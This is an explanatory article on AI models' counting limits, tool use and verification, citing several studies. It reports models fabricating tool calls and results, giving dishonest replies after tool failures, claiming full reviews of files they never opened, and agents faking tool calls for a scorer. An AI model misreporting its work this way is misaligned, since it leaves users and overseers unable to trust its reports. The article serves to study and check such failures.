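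Written-out steps also help models count items scattered through a longer text. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), the median accuracy of direct answers in short passages was 100% for 3 items, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Across all the lengths tested, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points in 12 groups of models. Even with reasoning, models still failed when a long passage contained many items, because they have to find every one. A model with an independent 1% chance of missing each item would count 20 items correctly 82% of the time and 100 items 37% of the time. The chance of a miss also rises with the length of the text.

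Dai and Fan found that reasoning usually adds little on long lists of identical items, which have nothing to mark the model's place. A written tally is better suited to clauses with headings or rows with reference numbers, especially if the model copies the heading or number next to each count.

### Code

A single line of Python counts the letters:

`"strawberry".count("r")`

When Xu and Ma asked coding models to write Python, the programs solved the counting tasks perfectly, but the same models often failed when the question didn't ask for code.

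Code also helps with much harder counts. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), the main model answered 392 counting questions about diagrams, such as how many paths run through a network. It was right 63% of the time without code and 93% with it. Almost every program ran, and none exceeded the time limit, so nearly all the remaining errors came from programs that returned a wrong number.

A program can easily count the wrong thing. To find how often a contract mentions a lease, a model might write `text.count("lease")`, which also counts "release" and "leased" but misses "Lease" with a capital letter. The program runs as written, and the total looks plausible. A user who can't read Python can still ask for a list of the matches with a few words of context and look for ones that don't belong.

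### Whether the model uses the tool

Code helps only if the model runs it. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, gave models a calculator and compared three conditions: no calculator, compulsory use, and a free choice. One task consisted of 1,319 word problems with large numbers, and another of 1,000 multiplications of two to seven numbers. The table gives the results for six open models when they could choose:

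| Model | Word problems: used calculator | Word problems: correct | Multiplication: used calculator | Multiplication: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31% | 65% | 61% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63% | 61% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 56% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 5% | 51% | 11% | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 2% | 100% | 0% |

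Mistral rarely used the calculator and got most of the multiplications wrong. In a third task, squaring numbers of up to 40 digits, the calculator would have corrected 656 of Mistral's 1,000 answers, but the model didn't use it for 305 of them. Llama used the calculator for every multiplication and still got none right, so a record that a tool ran doesn't prove that the model used it properly.

GPT-5.5, the only leading commercial model in the study, also failed to use the calculator in many cases where it would have helped with the word problems. When Wu and colleagues asked the models beforehand whether they needed help, the answers poorly predicted whether a tool would improve the result. GPT-5.5 sometimes answered that it needed no help and then used the calculator.

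Other measurements show models using tools too often. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports between 2,100 and 4,400 calls on 2,250 fairly simple tasks. Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Another paper, which shares the main title *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) with Wu and colleagues' paper, found that six models usually called a tool when they needed one but often called one when they shouldn't have, for example when the request lacked information the tool required.

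These results are compatible, because whether a model calls a tool depends on the model, the task and the software around the model. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with one interface and 93.5% with another. The software can be at fault even in a product built around a strong model, as when ChatGPT's voice mode answered the "seventeen" question without passing it on. For counting, an unnecessary call wastes a little time, but a missing one can produce a wrong total, so it makes sense to ask for code explicitly and then check that it ran.

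The same paper shows how a model can report a result that no tool produced. Among runs with semantically wrong results, the share with fabricated tool use ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for a small version of Llama. Commercial models had 469 such runs in which no tool ran. In 462 of them, the model wrote its tool request and its final answer in a single response. The software read the final answer first and ended the run without carrying out the request. A developer could largely prevent this by making the model stop after each request and wait for the result.

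### Retraining on counting

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. When Xu and Ma fine-tuned Llama 3 on one counting task at a time, with worked reasoning in the training examples, they found both gains and harm. Each row of the table is a version of the model, and each column is a test:

| Trained on | Count a letter | Word length | Count distinct letters | School mathematics |
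|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 34.6% | 74.6% | 57.8% | 78.9% |
| Counting a letter | 70.4% | 64.4% | 35.0% | 77.9% |
| Word length | 28.2% | 74.2% | 22.8% | 77.1% |
| Counting distinct letters | 45.0% | 39.4% | 87.2% | 72.9% |

Training a model on one kind of count usually made it worse at the others, and training on word length didn't improve its answers about word length. Mixing the examples with other training data would probably reduce this damage, but the results suggest that a model doesn't learn to count in general from practice on one kind of question.

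Training can also improve performance on a famous question without fixing the underlying weakness. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reproduces replies from November 2025 in which leading chatbots counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly but failed on small variations of the question. Gemini, for instance, gave a wrong answer when the word had an extra r and the question included a distracting parenthesis. These examples are a selection from a few attempts, so they don't show how often the chatbots fail. The paper presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original question.

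### Changing what the model reads

Developers can avoid tokens made of several letters by building models that read bytes. A byte is a small unit of computer storage that can hold one plain English letter, so "strawberry" reaches the model as ten units instead of three.

In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained byte-level and ordinary models of about 400 million parameters and tested them on CUTE, a set of tasks such as inserting letters into words. After further training on these tasks alone, the byte-level model scored 97.5% and the ordinary one 46.4%. When the tasks made up only 1% of the further training data, the scores were 55.8% and 33.1%, so reading bytes doesn't guarantee good spelling. The ordinary model trained 3.2 times as fast as the byte-level one and ran 3.6 times as fast.

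Byte-level models keep their advantage on spelling at larger sizes. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports CUTE scores of 99.93% for a byte-level model with 3 billion parameters and 80.83% for an ordinary model of the same size. The byte-level models also did better on a broad set of text tasks, but they used more computation because the same text takes up about four times as many positions. When both kinds of model were trained with the same amount of computation, ordinary models predicted text better at every amount tested.

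Researchers can also convert an existing model. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) turned the open model Olmo 3 7B into a byte-level model with less than 1% of the training data typically needed to build a model from scratch. Its CUTE score rose from 56.9% to 78.6%, partly because they added training examples similar to the test. Its score on school mathematics fell from 73.1% to 68.0%. The researchers attribute most of the model's losses to the additional training in general, not to the switch to bytes.

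A cheaper approach is to show a picture of the text to a model that can read images. In *See the Text* (2025), this raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at counting letters from 57.99% to 63.83% on 5,000 questions. That is a modest gain from a low starting point, and running code would do far better.

None of these changes is likely to help much with long lists, where each item already has at least one token of its own.

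### Telling the model about its tools

A list of available tools could stop a model from promising to time a run when it has no timer, but it doesn't stop false claims about what a tool returned. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested such claims in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash an accurate description of one tool, made it call the tool, and always returned something unusable, such as a bank balance of "#Zx!!". With a prompt similar to those businesses use, 14.1% of the replies were dishonest by the researchers' definition. In these replies, the model either presented a value that the result didn't support or gave a false reason for withholding it, such as having no access to account balances.

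Telling the model that the tool had failed made a much larger difference. None of the 172 replies was dishonest when the result included an explicit error message, compared with 45.3% of replies when the result was labelled "ok" but the value had been blacked out.

When results broke off before the requested value, models replied dishonestly only 3.5% of the time. This figure may understate the risk for counting, because the value in the test was visibly missing. Counting a spreadsheet that has lost its last 200 rows still gives an ordinary-looking total.

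Sethi and colleagues then added a short instruction to the prompt. It required the model to state the retrieval status as "OK" or "FAILED" on a line before its answer, and it listed what counts as a failure. Dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to report failure, reduced them only to 4.5–6.5%. The status line also worked in three widely used software frameworks, though less well. In one, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1%.

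A user can easily adapt this by asking a model to begin with "COMPLETE" or "INCOMPLETE" and to list any pages or rows it didn't process. But every tool result in the test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. The published results don't show how often the instruction causes false alarms when the tool works.

### Training models to admit incomplete work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to o3's fabrications by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure.

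Smyth and colleagues tested later models on a different kind of task, one that is possible but tedious. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as a software team's backlog or a set of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted in the models' context windows. A program then checked the record of tool calls to see which files each model had opened. The test was lenient, since a file counted as covered if the model had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else.

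Even so, the models left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading, because it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Runs with a file left unread | Of these: claimed a full review | Of these: didn't mention the gap | Of these: admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
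| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |

Across the three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after introducing the training, 93.6% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. This suggests that learning to admit that a task is impossible carries over poorly to admitting that part of a possible task was skipped. The training may still have had some effect, since there was no untrained version for comparison. The study didn't include the GPT-6 models, which made fewer false reports in OpenAI's own tests.

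Models that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for models that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues deliberately built demanding collections of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates shouldn't be applied to a request to read three short documents.

### Checks a user can run

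An office can also test a model with planted defects. Before trusting a model to remove duplicates from a client list, someone can add 20 known duplicates and 20 pairs of similar but different clients to a copy of the list, then check which entries the model removes. The test should use the office's own kind of document at its usual length, because accuracy can change with both. The office also needs to repeat the test when the product switches to a new model.

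After the real job, a program can compare the old and new versions. If `before` and `after` are lists of the lines in each, this Python expression shows everything that has disappeared, including extra copies of repeated lines:

`Counter(before) - Counter(after)`

Swapping the two file names shows every new line, and a reworded line appears in both results. After a request to remove exact duplicates, the second result should be empty, and every line in the first should still have one copy in the new file. This check takes seconds and catches dropped passages, but it doesn't show whether a requested change was right.

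For a model's claims about its own work, such as "I read all 40 files", the tool log is much better evidence than the model's assurance. Asking "Did you really read them?" only produces another assurance. The log records which files the model opened, whether code ran, how many rows it loaded and what it returned. Comparing the number of rows loaded with the number in the original file is a quick way to catch truncated data.

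The log has to come from the software, not from the model's own text. Smyth and colleagues cite a METR investigation of an incident in which AI agents expected a scorer to inspect their records. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. If a product has no log, the user can ask for the code and run it separately.

### What a clean sample proves

Some work, such as sorting letters into complaints and inquiries, has no simple program to check it against. A person then has to inspect a random sample. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random checks all come out clean is

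(1 − p)^n

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if n random checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Thirty clean checks support "under 10%", and 300 support "under 1%". The confidence level means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a sample of 300 would come out clean no more than about 5% of the time.

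The rule depends on several assumptions:

- The sample is random and comes from all the work in question. The first 300 rows won't do, because errors often cluster, and the model may have lost its place near the end.
- The checks are independent. Three hundred records from three batches say little about future batches, since one misread rule can spoil a whole batch.
- The person checking notices every error. Someone who catches only 80% of them needs 375 clean checks to support "under 1%".
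- The person chooses the sample size in advance and counts every error found. One error in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

A checker looking for omissions has to sample from the source, because a dropped row can't appear in a sample of the output. For a list of patients' drugs, the checker would pick prescriptions from the records and look for them in the model's list.

An error rate under 1% may also be too high, since it still allows up to about 100 errors in a file of 10,000 rows. Supporting a claim of "under 0.1%" takes about 3,000 checks with no errors found. It may be quicker to have the model write a program and to check the program's rules instead.
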